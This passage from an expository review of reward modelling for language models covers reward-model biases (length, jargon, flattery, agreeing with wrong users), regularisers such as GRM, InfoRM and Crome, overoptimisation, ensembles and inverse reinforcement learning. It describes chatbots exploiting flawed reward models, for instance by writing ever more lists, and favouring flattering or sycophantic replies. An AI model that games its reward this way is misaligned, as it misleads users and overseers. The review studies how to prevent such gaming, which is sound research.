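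A gap might narrow and then level off because, as in the two-weight model, training removes only the part of the initial difference that the data bear on. It might also level off because the gradients shrink once a reward model gets most comparisons right, which may have slowed training before the data had their full effect.

These results come almost entirely from one-word answers, though the 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The controlled runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion weights. Christian and colleagues did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards, so we do not know how much a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" would change a page of advice.

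### Ten scores for one reply

The random seed can matter as well as the base model, as it did for McCoy and colleagues' question-forming networks. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) looked for similar variation in reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*.

Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, using about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the base, attached nine more scoring layers, and trained the ten layers separately for half a pass through the data. Each layer had only 2,048 weights. They describe the result as ten independently trained reward models, but all ten shared the same base.

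Even so, the layers often gave the same reply very different scores. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about 2 points. A 2-point gap between two replies would mean a strong preference for the higher-scoring one.

The disagreement would be harmless if the layers' scores differed only by an added constant. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured how far each layer scored the preferred reply above the rejected one, and found that this gap varied substantially too. So the layers differ by more than a constant, but they could still differ only in scale. Layers that scored the preferred reply 1, 2 and 4 points higher would all rank the two replies in the same order, so the variances do not show how often the layers disagreed about which reply was better.

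It is also unclear how much of this disagreement would remain after longer training. With the base frozen, training each layer is a logistic regression, which has no poor local minima. The ten layers should therefore move closer together with more training, and some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights. Ten reward models with separately trained bases, however, would have more ways to differ.

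To address this, Banerjee and colleagues penalised a chatbot more for changing its replies where the ten scores disagreed. In their test with GPT-2, this cut the share of training runs that did worse than the original model, as judged by a larger reward model, from 29% to 5%.

### Reading the reward from probabilities

A language model can also score replies without a new layer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train a language model on the comparisons directly. The reward is then implicit in how much training has changed the probability of each reply:

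r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant. If training doubles a reply's probability, its reward is 0.69β.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that implicit reward models consistently did worse than explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. This is puzzling because both kinds can be trained from the same base model, on the same comparisons, with the same loss.

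One proposed explanation was that an implicit model must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, and the explicit model 98.0%. But the implicit model never produced a valid route, so it had learned to recognise valid routes without learning to write them.

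Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit models rely more on the particular words in a reply. Suppose the training data rank "Yes" above "No", and the models must then choose between "Sure" and "Nope". If the base model's internal representations stay fixed, training the implicit model raises the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The probabilities of all other words change by the same factor, so the implicit model gives "Sure" and "Nope" equal rewards and can only guess between them.

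An explicit reward model scores each reply using the numbers that its base language model uses to represent it. Suppose these are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No", (0.8, 0.5) for "Sure" and (−0.7, 0.4) for "Nope". Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" moves the scoring weights in the direction of "Yes" minus "No", which is (2, 0). This raises the score of "Sure" and lowers that of "Nope", though neither reply was in the training data.

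In an experiment with longer replies, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. When they paraphrased the replies, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance. This is mathematically possible because, in longer replies, raising the reward of one reply can lower the reward of another that has the same meaning but uses different words.

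Explicit models were also more accurate on paraphrased and translated versions of ordinary chat data. But when Razin and colleagues trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, implicit models did as well or better, so neither method has the better inductive bias for every kind of new data. Explicit models can also be sensitive to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how to reverse a reward model's preference by searching for paraphrases that keep the meaning.

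If an explicit reward model's base is frozen and its scoring layer can fit every comparison, training follows the same widest-margin rule as for the classifiers described earlier. The margin depends on how the base represents the chosen and rejected replies, so someone must choose a base before the rule can rank reward functions. Chomsky likewise had to choose a notation before his symbol count could rank grammars.

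### Length, lists and flattery

The earlier example, in which training gave accuracy and length equal weight, assumed that the base represents both equally strongly. Suppose instead that one unit of length changes the base's numbers three times as much as one unit of accuracy. The smallest weights that fit the same comparisons now add 0.3 to the reward for each unit of accuracy and 2.7 for each unit of length. A feature prominent in the base can therefore become a shortcut, receiving most of the credit for choices people made for another reason.

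Researchers have studied reply length the most. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues showed in 2024 that longer replies are over-represented among the replies people chose. Reward models can therefore use length as a sign of quality even when the extra words add nothing.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write pairs of replies that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons.

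The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs across all five features, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. Lists caused the least disagreement, at about 13%, because people liked them nearly as often as the reward models did. A reward model's strong preference for a style is therefore not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

The training data help explain the preference for jargon. When only one of two replies contained jargon, people chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this difference would correctly predict that a narrow majority prefers jargon, but if two replies were otherwise identical, it would score the one with jargon higher every time. A chatbot trained on these scores could therefore learn to favor jargon in every reply, even though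 the preference in the data is slight.

People also liked jargon less in the controlled pairs than in the training data. This suggests that jargon in the training data often came with something else they liked, as length came with accuracy in the example.

The reward models chose flattering replies about half the time, roughly as often as people did, while chatbots asked to act as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. The similarity to people is only partly reassuring, because the reward models disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the individual pairs.

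*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. All five models tested showed a statistically significant bias of this kind, though four recent ones did much better than an older one. The paper counts this among the harder biases to remove because the signal for agreement overlaps with the signal for reward inside the model.

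Targeted comparisons can weaken some of a reward model's shortcuts. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the reply with the unwanted feature always lost. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, because the models had started out no more biased than people and the new pairs overcorrected them.

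Length bias is especially hard to correct because people sometimes want a longer reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues examined two methods that made reward models depend less on length. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply.

Length bias also arises without a reward model trained on comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues found in 2026 that replies grew longer when the reward came from written scoring guides. In those guides, 90.2% of the total weight went to criteria that rewarded a reply for including something, and longer replies met more of these criteria.

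### When does the default help?

The explicit models in the paraphrase experiment were trained on only eight different replies, yet they ranked new wordings correctly because pretraining had already given agreeing replies similar representations. Nothing would have led a network with random weights to treat "Sure" like "Yes".

A rough calculation shows how pretraining can make a few thousand comparisons informative. Suppose the base model represents 1,000 features of a reply, and people's choices depend on just one of them, either positively or negatively. Specifying the feature and its sign takes about 11 bits. By the countable hypothesis bound, if a reward model of this kind is trained on 3,000 comparisons, then with 99% probability its error rate on new comparisons is at most 4.5 percentage points higher than on those it has seen. If defining the feature from scratch took 100,000 bits,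 the bound would guarantee nothing. The example is simplified, since real preferences depend on many features.

The bound requires a code chosen before the comparisons arrive, and pretraining can supply one. But the bound covers only new comparisons of the same kind, not the unusual replies that optimisation can produce.

The same mechanism can produce a good reward model or a bad one. If the base represents accuracy three times as strongly as length, the effective weights become 2.7 and 0.3. The more accurate but shorter reply then leads by 2.1 points, whereas it trailed by 5.1 when the weights were reversed. Both reward models fit the same comparisons equally well. Whether the default helps depends on whether the features prominent in the base are the ones people care about.

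Sometimes the base does not make a useful feature prominent enough. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models from ten language models on a public set of comparisons. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74. When they added four measurements of each reply (its length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal), every model improved, and the best reached 0.84. As with the itch-scratching robot, a network could in principle have worked out some of these measurements, such as length, for itself. Length helped to predict what people wanted here, but a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores might still exploit it.

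Developers can look for inherited preferences by training reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. If the scores differ in the same way across several random seeds, the difference probably comes from the base models. Agreement between the reward models is weaker evidence that a preference came from the people who made the comparisons, since different base models may have learned the same bias from similar text.

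## Which explicit criteria help reward models?

Developers can add an explicit criterion to the training objective instead of accepting the default. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour rather than from comparisons, needed such criteria earlier, because one useless reward fits any behaviour.

### The reward that fits everything

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an agent acts optimally and looked for rewards that would make its actions optimal. They noted that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, since no action is then better than any other.

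Suppose someone always walks to work by route A, which passes one more park and two more cafés than route B. If each park is worth p to them and each café is worth c, this choice shows only that p + 2c is not negative. The values (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) for (p, c) all fit.

Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the agent's next-best action much worse than the one it takes. They also capped each reward and subtracted a penalty on size. For the walker, with a cap of 1, their criterion maximises

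p + 2c − λ(|p| + |c|).

This selects (1, 1) when λ is 0.5 and (0, 1) when λ is 1.5. When λ is 3 it selects (0, 0), so too strong a penalty leads to the useless reward again.

In 2006 Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich ranked rewards only by the size of their weights. Their maximum-margin method chooses the smallest weights that make the observed behaviour score higher than every alternative by a required margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the observed behaviour. If route A has to score at least 1 higher, the smallest weights are (0.2, 0.4).

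The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, ranks predictions about behaviour rather than ranking rewards. Many ways of assigning probabilities to the routes give the right average numbers of parks and cafés, and the method chooses the one that spreads probability most evenly. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a route is proportional to e^(reward), which for two routes is the Bradley-Terry model. If the walker takes route A on nine days out of ten, p + 2c must equal ln 9, about 2.2. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it predicts that the walker takes route A on five days out of ten. But the method doesn't choose among the many values of p and c that give 2.2.

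A prior can settle choices that maximum entropy leaves open. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian method that ranks rewards by their prior probability times the probability they give to the observed behaviour. Of the values that give 2.2, a bell-curve prior centred on zero favours (0.44, 0.88), while a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, favours (0, 1.1).

### What developers add to the loss

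Reward models face much the same problem as the maximum-entropy method. A reward function that is zero everywhere does not fit comparisons on which people mostly agree, but many other reward functions do. A reward model's scores can also keep growing during training, because the loss never reaches zero. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the scores of reward models trained on graded judgements grew to extreme values without a penalty and stayed bounded with one.

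Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty called batch sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR):

λ × (average score in the batch)².

If a batch contains one pair of replies with scores of 104 and 101, the square of the average score is about 10,506. Scores of 1.5 and −1.5 also differ by 3, so they predict the same choice, but the square of their average is zero. The term therefore helps to determine the constant that comparisons don't.

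The penalty does not directly limit the gap between two scores, since 100 and −100 also average zero. Hong and colleagues nevertheless say it curbs extreme scores. They found that the scoring layer's weights hardly change in size during training, so the gaps grow because training stretches the base model's internal representations, some more than others. The gradient they give for the penalty is proportional to each individual score. Their explanation therefore fits a penalty on the average of the squared scores, but the one they wrote down is the square of the average score.

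A second approach tries to protect what the base model already knows. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, and early training can distort the base's representations to suit it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the old layer that predicts words and train both layers on the same representations. Their generalizable reward model (GRM) minimises

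(1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text loss.

In the version Yang and colleagues recommend, the text loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the reply that people chose. The criterion favours reward functions whose representations can still predict text. The reward models that still differed by base model after more than 630,000 comparisons were trained this way. Yang and colleagues derived this loss by imagining an adversary that trains a chatbot to exploit the reward model. Their derivation uses a formula to link the reward to the probabilities of replies, but they dropped that link in practice, so the derivation motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

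*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how much information about a reply can reach the score. Its model summarises each reply as a list of numbers with some random noise, and calculates the score from that list alone. The penalty is β times the difference between each number's distribution and a fixed bell curve. Suppose the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A number that follows this curve for every reply adds no penalty and carries no information. A number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 differs from the curve by about 5.5 bits. This resembles MDL, except that the penalty is for describing the reply rather than the reward function.

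A fourth criterion is invariance, which means that some changes to a reply should leave its score alone. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome that adds two kinds of artificial comparison. In one kind, a language model picks a quality such as factual accuracy and rewrites a reply to make it better or worse in that respect. In the other, they take two replies to one question, attach them to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Each tie adds a loss of

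−½[ln sigmoid(d) + ln sigmoid(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when d is zero, and rises to 1.55 when d is 3.

These terms have very different effects on the earlier example, where accuracy and length always rose together and any two non-negative weights summing to 3 fitted equally well. Adding a constant to the rewards can satisfy BSR, whatever the weights. With GRM, the outcome depends on how the base model represents the two qualities. InfoRM needs to store only one number, since either quality predicts the other, and accuracy takes as much information to store as length. Crome's tie loss can distinguish the two qualities, because one off-topic reply can be longer than another even though neither is accurate. The loss is 0.95 when both weights are 1.5, and falls to 0.69 when accuracy has a weight of 3 and length has a weight of 0.

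Even Crome doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length, because a large network could learn to ignore it in off-topic replies and still reward it everywhere else. The rewritten replies should make this less likely, provided the language model can change a reply's accuracy without changing its length.

### Do they judge unfamiliar replies better?

Three of the four teams measured how often their reward models agreed with the preferred answer on comparisons unlike the training data. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. RewardBench and RM-Bench are public collections that cover chat, safety and reasoning.

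| Method | Base model and number of comparisons | Test | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | Llama 8B, 80,000 | RM-Bench | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| GRM | Gemma 2B, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| GRM | Gemma 2B, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| GRM | Mistral 7B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| GRM | Mistral 7B, 40,000 | RewardBench | 68.2% | 78.4% |
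| Crome | Gemma 9B, UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Crome | Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 72.7% | 80.8% |

GRM helped most when comparisons were scarce. With Mistral, it added about ten percentage points when training used 40,000 comparisons but only 1.3 when it used 400,000, as we would expect from a criterion that fills in for missing data. It also helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. With Gemma and 400,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training collection only from 72.1% to 73.2%.

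BSR left the total unchanged, but it changed accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse reply has the more elaborate style, and on its easy pairs, where the better reply does. As Hong and colleagues strengthened the penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. The reward model seems to have relied less on style, which helped on hard pairs and hurt on easy ones. The tradeoff could still be worthwhile, because a chatbot in training can easily add style to a bad reply.

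Hong and colleagues also distinguished the effect of new prompts from the effect of replies by new language models. They took replies from 17 language models and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. An ordinary reward model trained on this data put about 85% of pairs in the same order as ArmoRM when only the prompts were new, and about 79% when the replies also came from four new language models (calculated from their rank correlations of 0.705 and 0.587). In every condition, BSR agreed best with ArmoRM, and another method, which divided out the size of the scores altogether, did worse than ordinary training.

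Part of Crome's gain comes from having more varied data. An earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons reached 83.5% with the same Gemma model, and it beat Crome on RewardBench's hardest chat questions by 69.2% to 65.8%. Crome improved most on safety, from 69.3% to 84.1%. The best choice of ties depended on the test. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which alters replies without changing their meaning, Srivastava and colleagues did better by rewriting the worse reply to match the better one's content.

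*reWordBench* (2025), which introduced that test, takes a more direct approach and trains a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered wording on RewardBench's hard chat questions, and it also helped with alterations other than paraphrase. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead corrects a reward model after training. It finds internal features that become unusually active when a harmless rewording reverses a preference, and suppresses them.

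### Do they prevent overoptimisation?

Better accuracy matters less if a chatbot can still produce replies that the reward model overrates. In overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the replies falls. To study this in 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled comparisons to train a smaller reward model, then scored the replies that the smaller model selected.

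They found that with best-of-N sampling, the gold score changes roughly as

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the replies have moved from what the language model originally wrote. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks when N is about 147, and is back where it started when N is about 24 million. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with a different formula.

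Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test with 20,000 comparisons. In best-of-N sampling with up to 405 replies per prompt, a GRM based on Mistral 7B raised the average gold score by about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, gold scores began to fall early in training with the ordinary reward models, but with GRM they rose along with the reward model's own score. GRM also held up when the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of the labels.

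Miao and colleagues found the same pattern with InfoRM and small Pythia models. They compared InfoRM with the usual precaution of penalising the chatbot for moving far from the original language model. Raising this penalty reduced overoptimisation at first, but beyond a strength of 0.001 it also held back the chatbot's real improvement. InfoRM did better than the penalty at every strength they tried. The penalty limits how hard the chatbot can optimise a reward but doesn't improve the reward itself.

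In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model stopped improving in the second half of training, while the one trained with BSR kept improving. They then trained chatbots with the larger Llama reward models. GPT-4 compared the chatbots' replies with a standard set, using a method that corrects for length. The win rate was 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with BSR. This is a gain of only 0.6 percentage points, which Hong and colleagues report as a 7% increase. The drop in average reply length, from 2,180 to 1,337, was much clearer.

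Srivastava and colleagues used Crome to select replies, not to train a chatbot. When each reward model chose from four replies, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and the ordinary model's choice 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. With 32 replies, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome's lead grew from 14 to 23 percentage points, although choosing among 32 replies is a mild search compared with reinforcement learning.

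All of these tests use a model in place of human judges. If the gold model overrates lists, a smaller model trained on its labels may learn to overrate them too, and both scores will rise as the chatbot writes more lists. GPT-4 has its own biases, and Miao and colleagues noticed that its judgments depended on how they phrased the instructions. The experiments are good evidence that the criteria bring a reward model closer to the model that replaces human judges when a chatbot is optimized against it, but weaker evidence that they bring it closer to human judgment.

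InfoRM also provides a warning sign that does not require a gold model. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify replies that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the point. In InfoRM's summaries, most of these replies lay far from the ones the chatbot wrote before training. When they trained a chatbot with an ordinary reward model, their measure of this distance jumped between steps 600 and 700. A developer could use such a jump to decide when to stop training.

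### Keeping several rewards

Developers can also train several reward models that fit the comparisons, rather than choose one, and reward only replies that all of them score highly. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One of their rules uses the lowest score that any model gives a reply, and another subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. Both rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling. They reduced it in reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

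This kind of pessimism can prevent improvements, as the accuracy-and-length example shows. The new reply was more accurate than its rival but shorter, and its lead ranged from −6 to 3 across the weights that fit the comparisons. If the chatbot currently writes the rival, switching to the new reply could lose 6, so a pessimist keeps the rival. If the chatbot currently writes the new reply, switching to the rival could lose 3, so a pessimist keeps the new reply. The rule keeps whichever reply is the baseline, even though the comparisons are the same in both cases. If people care only about accuracy, a chatbot that starts with the rival misses a gain of 3.

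Taking the lowest raw score avoids naming a baseline, but the result then depends on constants added to each model's scores. Suppose one reward model gives the rival 0 and the new reply 3, and a second gives the rival 6 and the new reply 0. The lowest scores are 0 and 0, a tie. If we add 1 to every score from the first model, the rival wins by 1 to 0. If we add 1 to every score from the second model, the new reply wins by 1 to 0. Comparisons don't determine these constants, so developers need to make the scores comparable first, for example by subtracting each model's score for a reference reply.

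A less cautious approach is to average the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner seeking the highest expected reward should act on the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If every split between accuracy and length is equally likely, the average is (1.5, 1.5). Gradient descent from zero would produce the same reward function, so the ensemble adds nothing in this case.

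Banerjee and colleagues take a middle course, in which the chatbot multiplies the original probability of each reply by

e^(score / (β × variance)),

and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 1, a score of 2 with a variance of 1 multiplies a reply's probability by 7.4. A score of 4 with a variance of 4 multiplies it by only 2.7. In a simulation with three possible replies, this kind of caution cut the chance of doing worse than random choice from 39% to about 0.15%. The simulation assumed, however, that errors average out to zero and that the learner knows how large they tend to be. It had no errors that every reward model shared.

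Shared errors are the main weakness of ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data but could give very different scores once a chatbot began to optimise against one of them. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in the random seed for reward training. But some problems survived in every ensemble, and a pessimistic rule doesn't help when even the lowest score is too high. For example, chatbots trained to be helpful wrote more and more lists, because all the reward models gave lists higher scores.

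Later work supports both parts of this finding. Christian and colleagues found lasting differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, which suggests that separate pretraining helps because it creates disagreements that a new random seed would not. But an ensemble of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another* would probably still favour replies that agree with the user, since all five had that bias.

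People also judged the results directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They found that a chatbot trained in the ordinary way had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, although the reward model's score rose throughout. Human ratings stayed steady between those two steps under an ensemble rule. The ratings kept improving under the paper's own method, which discourages replies unlike those in the reward model's training data.

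Yang and colleagues found that an ensemble of three reward models raised Gemma's accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 76.8%, about half of GRM's gain. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained with InfoRM to one trained with an ensemble by 43% to 24%. Ensembles and explicit criteria can also be combined. Miao and colleagues built an ensemble of InfoRM models, which beat the ordinary ensemble by 49% to 16%.

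### Asking the question that separates them

A criterion that treats accuracy and length alike cannot choose between weights of (3, 0) and (0, 3) on them, because the two are equally large and equally simple. The right choice depends on what people want, so somebody has to ask them, and it is hard to find the right question to ask.

We can rank questions by how much information we expect their answers to provide. Suppose the weights are (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) or (0, 3), with equal probability. Identifying the right pair takes 1.58 bits. More comparisons of the original kind provide no information. If the more accurate reply is two units shorter, the three candidates lead to very different predictions, and a single answer provides 0.63 bits on average.

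A developer can find such questions by looking for disagreement among an ensemble's members, the same disagreement that makes a pessimist stay put. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), asking people about the pairs on which their ensemble's predictions varied most. They called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement can be greatest on odd cases that matter little to the task, and it can't reveal an error that all the members share.

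Srivastava and colleagues made the same choice with fewer resources, by keeping only the artificial comparisons that an ordinary reward model got wrong or judged with low confidence. They could identify the wrong answers because the language model that wrote each comparison also labelled which reply was better. If those labels are wrong about what makes a reply good, the filter will favour the mislabelled comparisons.

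Developers cannot tell from ordinary validation which reward models need more comparisons. Among the small reward models that Coste and colleagues trained, the one with the worst validation loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were. Developers can also keep retraining reward models on fresh human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

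A few well-chosen new human comparisons can correct a reward model's preference for length that no general criterion would detect, but people can judge only a tiny share of possible replies, while a criterion such as GRM's applies to all the others. It makes sense to collect human judgements where plausible reward functions disagree and a chatbot is likely to exploit the difference, and to rely on the criterion elsewhere.

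### Which gains have other researchers reproduced?

Ensembles have the best independent support. The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Miao and colleagues, and the study with human ratings, all tested ensembles as rivals to their own methods, so the researchers had no reason to favor ensembles. Yang and colleagues still found that ensembles consistently improved accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, and the human ratings showed that an ensemble could prevent a decline. The gains were usually smaller than those from each team's own method, which we would expect whether or not that method was really better.

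The results described here for GRM, InfoRM and Crome come from the teams that invented these methods, but GRM and Crome did well on public tests that other people had designed. Both teams also repeated the comparison with more than one base model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) develops InfoRM further, but it presents the method as its own, so it isn't independent confirmation. Crome's general idea has some separate support from *reWordBench*, where a different way of training for invariance also led to better replies, which won up to 59% of comparisons with replies obtained using an ordinary reward model.

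The closest outside test of BSR was discouraging. *BaseReward* (2025), which concerns reward models that handle images as well as text, tried a related penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values. It also tried dividing scores by the logarithm of the reply's length. The final training recipe used neither. This suggests that Hong and colleagues' results may not carry over to every reward model, but it does not refute them, because the penalty and the task were different.

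The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that many regularisation methods have been published in the literature but disappeared by the next version of the models they were meant to improve.

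## Must people supply the criterion themselves?

General criteria such as small weights and short descriptions contain no information about people. Such criteria could still be enough to identify people's preferences if the real ones were the simplest that fit their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unlikely and that a learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot learn by watching them.

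### What behaviour leaves open

People often act against their own interests, so anyone who infers what they want from what they do has two unknowns to find. One is the reward function R. The other is the planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. More observation cannot help it, but many pairs of planner and reward still fit. For someone who always walks to work past two cafés, these include:

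- a rational planner with reward R, for a person who likes cafés and picks the best route
- an anti-rational planner with reward −R, for a person who dislikes cafés and picks the worst route
- a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes.

All four predict the same walk, but an assistant that tried to satisfy the inferred reward would look for more cafés under R and avoid them under −R. Every reward function fits every policy, because one can always define a planner that produces the policy from the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that if an agent knows nothing about the true reward, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

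Developers of reward models rule out the reversed pair by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. This is why they use the standard Bradley-Terry formula, sigmoid(r₁ − r₂). If they used sigmoid(r₂ − r₁) instead, training would fit the comparisons equally well with the sign of every reward flipped, and a chatbot optimised for those rewards would write the replies people like least.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

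Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits, and the instruction "ignore the reward and do this" adds 50. The pair with no reward then takes at most 1,000,050 bits. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns the intended pair into a program for the policy. If that instruction also takes 50 bits, the intended pair must take at least 999,950, because otherwise the two together would be shorter than the shortest program. The intended pair can therefore be at most 100 bits shorter than the pair with no reward.

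Armstrong and Mindermann think the pair that captures what the person really wants is probably much longer, because it has to record how far each choice departs from those wants, while the pair with no reward records no biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, so a full account of someone's biases includes judgements that their behaviour doesn't determine.

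Counting computing time as well as length does not help, because following a policy directly is about as fast as any other way of producing it. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours a reward of zero. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude pairs in which one of them is trivial, but other bad pairs could split the complexity in any proportion, including equally.

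Critics have replied that a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. If people have something like a reward and a planner in their heads, the shortest program for their behaviour may go through both. If the intended pair were even 100 bits shorter than its rivals, a learner that halves the prior for each extra bit would consider it about 10³⁰ times more probable. Critics add that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and someone could always replace these with an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

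These replies show that Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved that the intended pair is longer, a claim they present as a conjecture. The comparison with physics is less convincing. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use whichever description is shortest, but an assistant has to act on the reward alone, so it matters how the description is divided into planner and reward. It is also doubtful that the brain contains a separate planner and reward that the shortest program could reveal.

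The pair with both signs reversed is harder to dismiss. "Pick the lowest" takes no longer to write than "pick the highest", and a reward of −1 for a café takes as many bits as a reward of 1. The L1 and L2 penalties are also the same for both rewards. Even if no pair were shorter than the intended one, the reversed pair could be just as short.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that would break such ties "normative" because they concern what counts as a mistake. The mildest is that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which excludes the anti-rational planner. The Bradley-Terry model makes the much stronger assumption that all mistakes are random. If labellers consistently overrate confident answers, it treats their mistake as a preference for confidence. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together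 with people's preferences.

Looking inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her choice fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would show whether she estimated her chances from her cards or from his manner. With a real brain, researchers would first have to work out which activity represents the cards.

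### People as judges of hypotheses

If people have to contribute something beyond data, they could judge directly which hypotheses are plausible. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to use such judgements. Suppose a developer has past questions with known answers, and wants answers to new questions of a different kind, such as forecasts for the coming years. An ordinary network would learn from the past questions and extend whatever pattern its training happened to favour. Christiano would have the learner search for a text Z, perhaps a few pages of background assumptions and rules of thumb, that maximises

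log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

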